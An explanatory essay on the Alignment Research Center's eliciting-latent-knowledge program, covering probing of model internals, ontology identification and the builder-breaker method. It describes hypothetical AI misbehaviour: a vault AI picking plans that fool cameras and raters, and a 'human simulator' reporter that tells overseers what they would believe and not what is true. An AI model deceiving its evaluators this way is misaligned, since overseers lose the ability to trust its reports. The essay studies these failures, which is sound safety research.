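# Why the eliciting-latent-knowledge program declined to assume readable representations

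## What it means to read a model's knowledge from its internals

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Latent knowledge means the facts that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state in its outputs. The problem is how to train a model to report those facts truthfully, including when no human can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the problem. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

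Paul Christiano founded the nonprofit ARC after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and is now ARC's executive director. He wrote the report with Mark Xu of ARC and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is now at METR, which evaluates AI systems.

A neural network is a long calculation, and whoever runs it can inspect every number in it. If one of those numbers stood for "the diamond is gone", a person could read it directly instead of asking the model. Christiano and colleagues declined to assume that such a number would exist. Exactly what they declined to assume depends on what it means for knowledge to be "in" a network, a phrase people use in several ways.

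### The vault and its camera

The report uses a toy scenario in which a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that no person knows how to operate them well. A person can watch the room through a camera, but an AI has to operate the machinery.

This AI's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate plan, then predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out the plan. Humans rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks through many plans for one whose video scores well. Nobody has to understand the plan itself, so the system could stop robberies too clever for human guards.

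The weakness is that the search ranks plans by how their videos look, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake scores well, as does one that keeps the real diamond on its pedestal. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes a version in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera lens, and the raters approve. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues were unwilling to rely on them, partly because a capable enough search might find plans that beat every sensor at once, and partly because they disliked the prospect of owners adding more and more sensors to guard against their own security system. They wanted to ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really happening.

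### What an accurate forecast requires

Asking the predictor a question only makes sense if it has the answer. The report argues that it does, and the argument is easiest to follow with a Bayes net, a graph of variables and their probabilistic dependencies. The variables can be high-level ("is the diamond in the room?") or low-level ("what is the voltage on this wire?"), and an arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first. To make a forecast, the net fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the plan, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and outputs the probabilities for the rest of the video.

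Now take a plan that ends with the diamond gone and the camera still showing it. Suppose the net has already settled that the diamond leaves the room, and write $p$ for the probability it gives to camera tampering. Then

$$P(\text{diamond on screen}) = p \cdot P(\text{on screen} \mid \text{tampering}) + (1-p) \cdot P(\text{on screen} \mid \text{no tampering}).$$

A working camera in an empty room shows no diamond. If a net forecasts with probability 0.99 that the screen will show a diamond when the room is empty, it must put $p$, the probability of tampering, at 0.99 or higher. The tampering has to be represented somewhere in the net's variables, even though it doesn't appear in the output.

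The argument depends on that supposition, because a predictor that wrongly expected the robber to fail would forecast the same reassuring video without registering any tampering. One correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that a predictor knows about the tampering. The argument is much stronger for a predictor that is accurate over many plans, including ones where a failed robbery and a disguised robbery would eventually look different (for example, a lamp goes out in the vault but the picture stays bright). Christiano and colleagues accordingly hold that a model most clearly knows about an event when it correctly predicts the event's visible consequences.

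The report concedes that real networks do not reason by tidy inference in a Bayes net. They have activations instead of named variables. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing one input, and even a small network produces many of them. OthelloGPT, an eight-layer model trained on a board game, produces 512 unlabeled activations at each layer for every move in its input.

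ARC's intended tool for reading a predictor's knowledge is a reporter, an added component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People would train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answers, and hope that it stays truthful on hard ones. But a reporter could also earn a perfect training score by saying what a human viewer would believe. Interpretability researchers have long used a more modest tool called a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activations, labels each case with the true value of the property, fits the classifier, and tests it on new inputs.

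### Having a fact, encoding it, and encoding it readably

Someone who says that a network's knowledge is there in its activations could be making any of these claims:

- The model has the fact. The information is present in its computation, and its predictions depend on it.
- The model encodes the fact. Some function takes the activations and returns the fact.
- The model encodes the fact readably. That function is simple enough for people to find, and to recognise as correct when they have found it.

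ARC assumed that the predictor has the relevant facts and hoped that some function could recover them, but it did not assume that this function is simple.

Saying that a model "has" a fact tells us very little if it means only that the information is present in the model's activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved this kind of result for BERT, a language model. If BERT never gives two sentences the same activations, one could in principle recover each sentence from its activations. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, regardless of how BERT was trained. By the same reasoning, a predictor's activations would contain whatever the plan and the camera feed reveal about a robbery, even if the predictor had worked nothing out.

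"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives informal criteria for saying that a model knows a fact. They include that some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact in the real world, and that this tracking improves the model's predictions. Christiano and colleagues said they had no definition of knowledge. They thought they could do without one as long as every proposed training method failed in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew.

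Getting a fact out is a separate matter because it takes computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's information theory the messages reveal the enemy's plans, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An ordinary reader learns nothing. Their remedy is to measure information relative to a reader. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the reader can use, and define

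$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction error (in log loss) that any method in the family achieves, first without seeing $X$ and then with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this is Shannon's quantity. If it contains only realistic ones, the ciphertext scores close to zero and the decrypted text scores well, so computation can create usable information. I take the upshot for ELK to be that "is the fact in the activations?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the reader.

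For the vault, the hoped-for function would translate the predictor's variables into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say precisely what such functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist." Their intuition was that the predictor's variables correspond to reality somehow, since its forecasts are accurate, and that human concepts do too. On that view, a translation should be able to match the variables to the concepts through the reality they both correspond to.

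Requiring only that some function exists is also too weak, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows. It examines a standard test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The tester picks a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds one variable with its value from a different input, and checks that the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network passes the test for any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random, untrained weights scored 100% on a task about identifying the indirect object of a sentence, because the map itself supplied the needed structure. A sufficiently complicated reporter could do the same,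 and Christiano and colleagues had already worried that it might "make up" whatever structure the people checking it were looking for.

### Three grades of readability

A useful claim about readability needs a limit on the function that reads the internals. The strictest limit is that one neuron holds the fact, so reading it means looking at one number. Sutter and colleagues list this among the main hypotheses about how networks store information, and note the common objection that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A promising neuron could also be the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues mention that one might find a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond", which would agree with the desired neuron for "there is a diamond" except when someone has fooled the human.

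A looser limit allows one linear direction. The reader multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. This gives $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights, $h$ is the list of activations and $b$ is the constant. Reading a single neuron is the special case where all the weights but one are zero. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks generally store concepts in this way, and much of interpretability relies on this hypothesis.

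OthelloGPT shows how much can depend on the difference between a linear function and a slightly more complex one. The model learned to predict legal moves in the game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being told that a board existed. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and small two-layer networks did far better, which suggested that the model stored the board in a non-linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead probed for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

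| Probe on OthelloGPT | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| No probe: guess the commonest state of the square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear, black / white / empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer, black / white / empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 99.6% |

Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so recovering a piece's colour means combining whose piece it is with whose turn it is. This is an exclusive-or, which a weighted sum cannot compute. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. They pushed the activations along one of them to flip a piece, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

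This is good evidence that at least one network, trained only to predict, formed a representation of its world that people could read. It also shows that people can miss a readable concept by looking for it in their own terms. But Nanda and colleagues could tell that 75% was a failure and 99.6% a success because anyone can replay an Othello game and get the true board. The vault's owners would have no trustworthy labels for cases where the tampering was good enough to fool them.

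Even with labels, a probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing it with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict. In one experiment, on small transformers that had to pool the results of several studies, a shift in the data cut the probe's score (the share of variance explained) from 0.64 to 0.40, but it also cut the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 82% of the gap between floor and ceiling after the shift, compared with 78% before, so the lower score didn't necessarily mean that the model's representation had got worse.

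The loosest of the three limits allows any function up to some bound on its complexity. In an easy case from the report, the predictor has a variable for each position $(x, y, z)$ that records what is there, while a human thinks of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translation has to loop over all the positions, find the diamond, and check which of the human's options covers that position. A programmer could write this function in a few lines and anyone could see that it was right, even though a single neuron or direction doesn't have to hold the answer.

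It is much less clear how to set the bound in general. One could limit a function's parameters, its running time or the length of its description, and each limit would admit different functions. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to study how easily information can be extracted, but warned that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure, since a network with one hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. Five years later, Sutter and colleagues still saw no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

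How hard ELK is depends a lot on which of these limits hold for real predictors. Christiano and colleagues regarded the case where one neuron holds the answer as relatively straightforward, because people could check the neurons by hand or train the reporter with a penalty for using many of them. They thought ELK was harder when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the activations, and hardest when identifying the concept takes something more complex than the predictor itself. They did not claim to know that such predictors would arise. But the language models of 2021 contained plenty of computation that nobody could interpret, and under ARC's rules one plausible failure was enough to reject a training method.

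## How the program came to test proposals against the worst case (2011–2021)

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asked how to find human concepts in a machine's model of the world years before ARC did. Christiano and colleagues wrote that anyone who thought ELK important should give them much of the credit. The MIRI researchers mostly asked what a correct translation between two models would be, while ARC asked whether a given training method would find it and rejected any method that failed in even one plausible case. Christiano had set out that standard in a blog post earlier in 2021, but MIRI's older work already contained some of the reasons for it.

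### Finding a diamond in an unfamiliar model

The earliest write-up that ARC knew of was de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), from the Singularity Institute (MIRI's former name). De Blanc imagined programmers who define an AI's goal in terms of its model of the world, and asked what happens to the goal when the AI switches to a better model. For example, the goal might be to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the AI replaces its classical model with a quantum model that has no atoms, it is no longer clear what the goal refers to. The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the AI's sensory input, which keeps the same form when the model changes. De Blanc disliked that option because the input is only a proxy for what the programmers want, and the AI could tamper with it.

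De Blanc's alternative was to look for a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, so that the old goal could score the new states. Nobody has to label any states by hand, because the method picks the map that best lets each model simulate the other. Let $T^x$ be a model's table of transition probabilities for the action $x$, and $A$ its table of what the AI's sensors show in each state. With 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one, and $\phi^{-1}$ for a second map going back the other way (it need not be an exact inverse), the aim is

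$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \phi,$$

along with the same two conditions in the opposite direction. The first condition concerns what happens next: translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there and translating back should give roughly the new model's own forecast. The second requires matching states to look alike to the sensors.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor that has four squares in the old model and five in the new one. The AI can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal was still to stand at the right end, which is what most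 people would want.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would need too much computation for large models. Christiano and colleagues pointed to a problem that would remain even with unlimited computation. Suppose a thief has tampered with the sensors so that the true state of the vault, $X$, looks exactly like an untouched vault, $Y$. A map from $X$ to $Y$ meets both conditions very well, because $Y$ looks the same now and will keep looking the same. The translation would then describe the diamond as safe. They added that this probably wouldn't surprise de Blanc, who had never claimed to solve the worst case. It is a clear example of a method that does well on its test problem but fails in the situation ARC cared about.

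MIRI adopted the problem under the name ontology identification. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed it among the open technical problems in MIRI's research agenda. They asked how to locate the terms of a goal inside a world model, and which types of world model allow this. Soares discussed the problem further in a technical report, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), on agents that have to infer the universe they are part of. Diamonds became the standard example. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond has a crisp definition (carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms), so the difficulty can't come from the vagueness of human values.

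*Ontology identification*, an entry from the website Arbital, explains what makes it hard. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory input. People can interpret the output of such a program, since it should match the feed from a webcam, but they have no general rule for getting from the program's inner workings to the number of diamonds in the world. In an extreme case, the program might predict the webcam by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works out the next bits of the feed. To count diamonds, someone would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, and find its concept of diamond, if it had one.

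The entry's suggested remedy is to allow only hypotheses in a form that people know how to read. If every hypothesis were a Bayes net, for example, a programmer could ask for the cause of a picture of a diamond. But the entry also describes how such a restriction could backfire. An agent that can only consider worlds made of classical atoms will explain quantum experiments badly until it hypothesizes a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. Every atom in that hypothesis is easy to read, but counting them reveals nothing about real diamonds. A Bayes net could likewise end up simulating some other program, so its variables might not represent familiar things even in a familiar format.

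Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) approached the same difficulty from the human side. People care about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, rather than the raw data from their eyes. Their values are therefore functions of latent variables in their own models of the world. Wentworth asked which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to these latent variables, and what it means for them to correspond. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. Trees are more likely to have a counterpart, because a tree is a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree reveals something about the others. Even an alien with a radically different model could notice the pattern and use it for prediction. This is a reason to expect an accurate model to contain some human concepts, though it doesn't show how hard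 they would be to find.

Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020) brought the problem closer to ordinary machine learning. People can train a model to predict what Alice will say next and check its predictions, but they can't check its answer to "what is Alice thinking?", even if the model represents her thoughts in detail and uses them to predict her words. Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that supplies the checkable information would supply it too. What a bank statement will show is accessible in this sense, but how much money the customer really has may not be. Predicting Alice's words might take almost all the work needed to describe her thoughts, but the model would still need extra machinery to turn its representation into a description, and training it on her words doesn't reward developing that machinery.

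### Safety that does not depend on what networks learn

The worst-case standard comes from Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021). Christiano wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He observed that most proposed techniques depend on detailed facts about neural networks: what kinds of things they learn, how they generalise, and how this changes as they grow. He felt that it should be possible to avoid something as bad as egregious misalignment however those facts turned out. The form of a network's internal representations is one of these facts, so a method that works only if each concept corresponds to a single neuron would not meet the standard.

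Theorists often judge an algorithm by the input on which it does worst, and Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory (Filan, 2021). He also had practical reasons for testing proposals this way. Finding one way an algorithm could fail is usually easier than working out how it will typically behave, so a researcher can assess many ideas quickly and use very simple cases. A method that survives also has a good chance of working on future AI systems that nobody can describe yet. The ELK report adds that a technique relying on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might stop working soon after those systems reach human level, with little warning and too little time to develop another.

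Christiano accepted that the task might be impossible. He saw a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story, and said his optimism came from a collection of intuitions. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up hard cases that would explain why. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on at once. When the ELK report came out that December, he estimated about a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution and a 25% chance that the next year would bring enough progress to change the outlook. ARC thought that a solution that didn't need readable representations might exist, and that the chance of finding one justified several people's time. These estimates are not evidence that ARC thought readable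 representations were unlikely.

One objection to Christiano's failure stories is that their networks tend to simulate physics or run tidy logical deductions, and real networks don't. Christiano replied that powerful models would probably do similar things as part of a messier whole, and that he would distrust a technique that couldn't handle the simple version. He had seen no alignment proposal that worked *because* models were complicated. He wrote that a bigger, messier model is more likely to contain some neurons that people can easily understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. Finding many readable neurons in a network is therefore weak evidence that the one fact a human needs is readable too.

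### The world model made of atoms

Christiano's strangest example shows how far he was willing to stretch "plausible". The target is imitative generalization, a proposed training method meant to keep people in the loop. Ordinary training picks whatever model predicts the data best. Imitative generalization instead searches for a description $z$ of how the world works that people (with help from AI assistants) find believable and can use to make good predictions themselves. Roughly, it looks for the $z$ with the highest value of

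$$\log P(z) + \log P(\text{data} \mid z),$$

where the first term measures how believable people find $z$ and the second how well they predict the data with it. The hope is that people who understand $z$ can also tell when someone has hacked a camera.

Suppose that the best available description is entirely about atoms, and that it predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that people are made of. The training data are videos stored on a computer, which is also made of atoms, so there is an easy procedure for reading the stored bits off the simulation. The description needs only that procedure to predict the data, and nothing about which clumps of atoms are people, cameras or diamonds. If someone adds a correct statement about which clumps are diamonds, and people give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the first term falls by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. The second term doesn't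 change, because the predictions were already as good as they could be. The search therefore drops the statement, and people get an excellent forecast of the video without learning where the diamond is.

Christiano then looked for inconsistencies in his own story and found one. A computer can't run an atom-by-atom simulation of a world that includes that same computer. The story was impossible as he had told it, so a defender of imitative generalization could ignore it.

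Christiano repaired it by weakening the claim about atoms. Any real AI would have to reason about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still work at a lower level than people are used to, or in terms that are no more detailed than ours but alien to us. Statements linking those terms to human concepts would again be penalized without improving the predictions, so the difficulty would return. He concluded that something like this could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

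The revised story drops the impossible part but still relies on the claim that a model can predict well without an explicit dictionary between its terms and ours. It is also vaguer, because "alien but simpler" doesn't describe a particular model that anyone could examine, whereas people can check whether a computer could simulate its own atoms. The researcher Rohin Shah asked in the comments how Christiano decided that a failure story was compelling enough to act on. Christiano answered that he treated a story as "plausible until proven implausible" and so had a low bar.

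### The comparison with early cryptography

Christiano knew that this was looser than most theoretical computer science, where a worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world, as they can every vertex and edge of a graph. He called this a real and big divergence from traditional theory, and expected it to put theorists off.

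Christiano cited the beginning of modern cryptography as a precedent. Researchers then could have described their method as telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and changing the scheme if a story held up. This practice gradually led to formal definitions such as semantic security, which requires (roughly) that an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learns nothing about a message from its encrypted form, except perhaps its length. He said something similar happened with interactive proofs, where people worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

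The comparison supports his claim that informal failure stories can be the start of a rigorous field, but it is a weaker reason to expect that they will be. Christiano noted that most areas of theory move through this stage quickly, though he thought that was partly a matter of taste, and that very few people had yet tried his approach to alignment. Cryptography also differs in a way that affects how much weight an unlikely case should carry. Cryptographers plan for the worst case because an attacker will look for it, whereas nobody designs a neural network's representations to defeat the people reading them. The vault's search procedure resembles an attacker because it can find plans that fool the cameras, but it only chooses plans and does not control how the predictor stores information.

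### The rules of the game

The ELK report turned this way of working into a game between a builder and a breaker. One researcher can play both parts. Each round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy for getting a model to report what it knows.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how the humans who label the data reason.
3. The builder says what the ideal reporter would do in that test case.
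4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training strategy might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, and can demand more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy, though the builder often gets to revise the description of the ideal reporter first. The game can end with the builder reaching a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or with the breaker finding a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

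In practice the players leave many details unstated. A builder usually starts with a broad idea, and the breaker tries to rule out every strategy based on it. If that proves difficult, the builder adds details, which give the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compared this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because anyone could formalise it if necessary. They held the breaker to the same standard, so if a counterexample failed when someone tried to make it precise, they would take that as a warning that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

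The burden of proof still falls mostly on the builder. Christiano and colleagues let the breaker assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, regardless of how likely this is, because it is possible and seems a reasonable way to think about some parts of the world. They did exclude some silly cases, such as a reporter that answers truthfully except in 2022, when it says "banana". This reporter would fit training data from any other year, but they expected a realistic regularizer (a penalty added to the training loss to favour some equally well-fitting solutions over others) to eliminate it.

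Yudkowsky had described a related "methodology of foreseeable difficulties" in 2015. Christiano and colleagues said they were more willing than Yudkowsky to consider weird counterexamples, and that they didn't claim their method was necessary for aligning powerful AI. They wanted the method to let researchers find out quickly when they are wrong, as proof does in mathematics and experiment does in the sciences.

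### What the breaker has to show

A wrong answer is not enough for the breaker to win, because a model that is simply mistaken has no knowledge to elicit. The breaker has to make a case for each of these claims:

- The model understands the question. It would be enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete, and the situation should be a central example. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off is a central example of robbery. One who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not.
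- The model knows that the answer is wrong, for example because it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event that its reporter denies.

The claim about knowledge relies on ARC's informal criteria. The main one is that a feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. The feature must also do this on the particular input in question, so that the model's output scores much better in the real world than it would in a world where the reporter's answer was true.

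ARC's method makes a small assumption about representations. In a counterexample that meets all the criteria, something inside the predictor tracks whether the diamond is there, and the predictions depend on it. If a training strategy failed only for predictors with no such feature, a builder could fairly reply that those predictors didn't know the answer. Knowledge might exist without meeting all the criteria, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to argue about cases that met them.

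The premise is much weaker than a representation hypothesis, a general claim about how trained models store concepts. The premise allows the feature to be spread over millions of activations and many steps of the calculation, and extracting the feature could take an enormous program. Christiano and colleagues also said they assumed less than earlier writers on ontology identification about whether a predictor's internals would resemble a world model at all.

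### Easy questions and a tight budget

ARC considered the worst case for how the predictor might work, but it limited the questions that a proposal had to handle. It wanted only narrow elicitation, meaning truthful answers to questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. The Arbital entry had discussed the problem of whether an agent that learns nuclear physics should count carbon-14 as carbon when it makes diamonds. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside, and considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification".

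Some of their examples distinguish acceptable answers from false ones. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron, "it was random" is an acceptable answer, since people don't expect an explanation for a random choice. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris" only because a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain, saying that he answered from what he learned at school is plainly false. In another example, an AI might model the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects, but it should still say that this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago. If somebody has secretly swapped the chair for a copy, "it looks the same because nothing happened to it" is false, even if the swap used physics that no human understands.

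ARC wanted to separate the ordinary explanation for an observation from every other explanation that would fit it. The reporter wouldn't need to explain the alternatives. If it indicated only that something beyond human understanding had happened, that would be enough for the owners to reject the plan. Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this narrow elicitation would suffice for safety, because an AI that keeps people safe and leaves them room to grow wiser also lets them put off the hard questions about what they want. They acknowledged that it wouldn't by itself catch subtle manipulation, such as a clever conversation that leaves someone with views they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

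The other main condition was that a solution be competitive with what ARC called the "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would train if they didn't care about ELK. A solution had to use a similar amount of computation in training, run in a similar time, and predict about as well when nobody was asking it questions. Ideally the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needed. *My research methodology* applies the same condition to alignment in general, and rejects an algorithm if there is one plausible story in which it is uncompetitive, just as it does for egregious misalignment.

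A safe method that costs far more, or leaves out useful information, will lose to an unsafe one. In his 2020 essay, Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by running trials on quantities it can easily measure. It would let its code become unmaintainable and lose its customers' goodwill, because its measurements would show neither problem, and its competitors would overtake it. He thought people who relied only on what they could check would fare just as badly against AI systems that used all their knowledge.

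This condition also limits what a builder can do about readability. The Arbital entry's remedy is to allow only world models in a form that people can read. A builder can use this remedy only if those models predict as well as unrestricted ones and take about the same resources to train, and nobody in 2021 could show that they would. The builder therefore had to take the predictor as training had left it and add something that required few extra resources. The addition that required the fewest was a reporter trained on questions that people could already answer.

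## The reporter that says what a human would believe (December 2021)

Christiano and colleagues began the game with a simple reporter. They pictured the predictor as a large part that works out what is going on and a small part that turns the result into video. The reporter is a second output attached to the large part, and it answers questions in ordinary language.

The builder has a weak AI run the vault so that people can label the scenes reliably. Its plans are simple enough that anyone who watches the video and reads the list of actions can tell what happened. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but clumsily enough that viewers notice. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on people's answers about these scenes will still be truthful when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

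Christiano had described this plan earlier in 2021 in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. If an AI bought a stock because it had inferred from executives' meetings that a merger was coming, he wanted it to mention both the merger and the meetings. Seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers had given him the impression that many of the optimists expected to find a way to get capable models to generalise like this. Many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. Christiano had mostly avoided the plan because he feared that the AI would learn to game its training, but he wanted to find the simplest case where the plan fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

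The ELK report calls the plan "prima facie plausible", because the most natural way for the reporter to answer questions may be to put the predictor's understanding of a scene into words.

### Two ways to fill in the human's variables

In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people who label the data use Bayes nets with different variables. The people see the plan and the whole video, infer the values of their own variables ("where is the diamond?"), and answer each question from the relevant variables.

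ARC wanted training to produce a reporter that it called the direct translator, which would work as follows:

1. Take the probabilities that the predictor has inferred for its own variables.
2. Compute each of the human's variables from the predictor's variables that correspond to it.
3. Answer the question from the human variables that a person would have used.

The breaker points out that training could instead produce the human simulator:

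1. Take only the first part of the video, the plan and the predicted rest of the video.
2. Work out what a person would infer from them, and fill in the human's variables accordingly.
3. Answer the question from the same human variables.

Christiano wrote both procedures as formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, another post from 2021. Suppose that the AI and the human have both seen the observations $\omega$. The human has probabilities $P(s \mid \omega)$ for each possible history $s$ of the world, while the AI has probabilities $P'(s' \mid \omega)$ for histories $s'$ in its own terms. Let $c$ be the correct map from the AI's histories to the human's, and let $\text{Answer}(q, \cdot)$ read off the answer to question $q$ from probabilities over human histories. Then

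$$\text{direct translator} = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ c(P'(s' \mid \omega))\big), \qquad \text{human simulator} = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s \mid \omega)\big).$$

The simulator never uses $c$. It effectively has its own map, which takes one of the AI's histories, works out what the camera would show, and returns whatever a human would infer from that. In Christiano's example, one history has a real cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The correct map distinguishes the two histories, but the simulator's map turns both into "there is a cat" because the videos are the same.

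An appendix to the ELK report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to the state of their neighbours. The grid is the whole universe, and the predictor reasons about every cell. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the changing totals with objects, including one of size 5 that moves diagonally, which is really a pattern of five live cells. The direct translator determines how likely this object is to be at a given place and time by adding up the probabilities of all the predictor's histories in which the pattern appears there. The human simulator converts each history to block totals and works out which objects a human would infer from them. The two disagree if some other arrangement of cells produces the totals that humans associate with the object.

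### Why use a Bayes net at all?

The worst-case standard let the breaker use a Bayes net however unlikely it was that a real predictor would be one, but Christiano and colleagues had other reasons for thinking the test case informative:

- They thought a realistic predictor would probably use something like Bayes-net inference alongside rules of thumb, correlations, logical deduction and other methods.
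- They had tried other simple test cases, including a predictor that reasons by logical deduction, and similar counterexamples applied to all of them.
- They thought it would be strange for a reporter to work on messy predictors and fail on this tidy one, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* predicts that messiness in AI systems would, if anything, make honest reporting harder, though the difficulties might appear only at larger scales. As a caricature, a method that works on Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work on messy AI systems with up to a trillion, because most of a messy system's parameters wouldn't belong to one unified model.

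The third reason seems weaker than the other two. An honest reporter exists in the Bayes-net case, but the builder has to find it through training, and whether training finds it could depend on details the test case leaves open. One such detail is whether real networks tend to store human concepts in a simple form, as OthelloGPT stored "mine" and "yours". ARC did not assume this, but if it is true, the direct translator might be much easier to learn than it is in the breaker's story.

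### Why the training scores are identical

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. In every easy scene, the label records what a person believed after watching, and that belief is true. The human simulator matches the label because it computes what the person would believe, and the direct translator matches it because the belief is true. The loss depends only on the answers and the labels, so it is the same for both reporters.

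In ARC's more detailed version of the set-up, the reporter is trained using the state the predictor reaches after it has seen the actual video, which the labellers also see. If the reporter relied on a predicted video instead, a bad forecast could make the simulator's answers differ from the labellers'.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), which summarises a contest for solutions, gives a small example of how the reporters differ. Two scenes produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in the first, while in the second a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "Yes" for both scenes, while the direct translator answers "Yes" for the first and "No" for the second.

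Suppose, in a larger example with invented numbers, that the training set has 1,000 easy scenes. The diamond stays put in 900 of them, and somebody steals it in plain view in the other 100. After training, the owners face 100 thefts that no viewer could detect but that the predictor models perfectly.

| Invented example | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on 1,000 easy scenes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
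| Thefts reported out of 100 undetectable ones | 100 | 0 |

The owners would see only the first row. They could fill in the second only if they knew which scenes were thefts, which is what they wanted the reporter to tell them.

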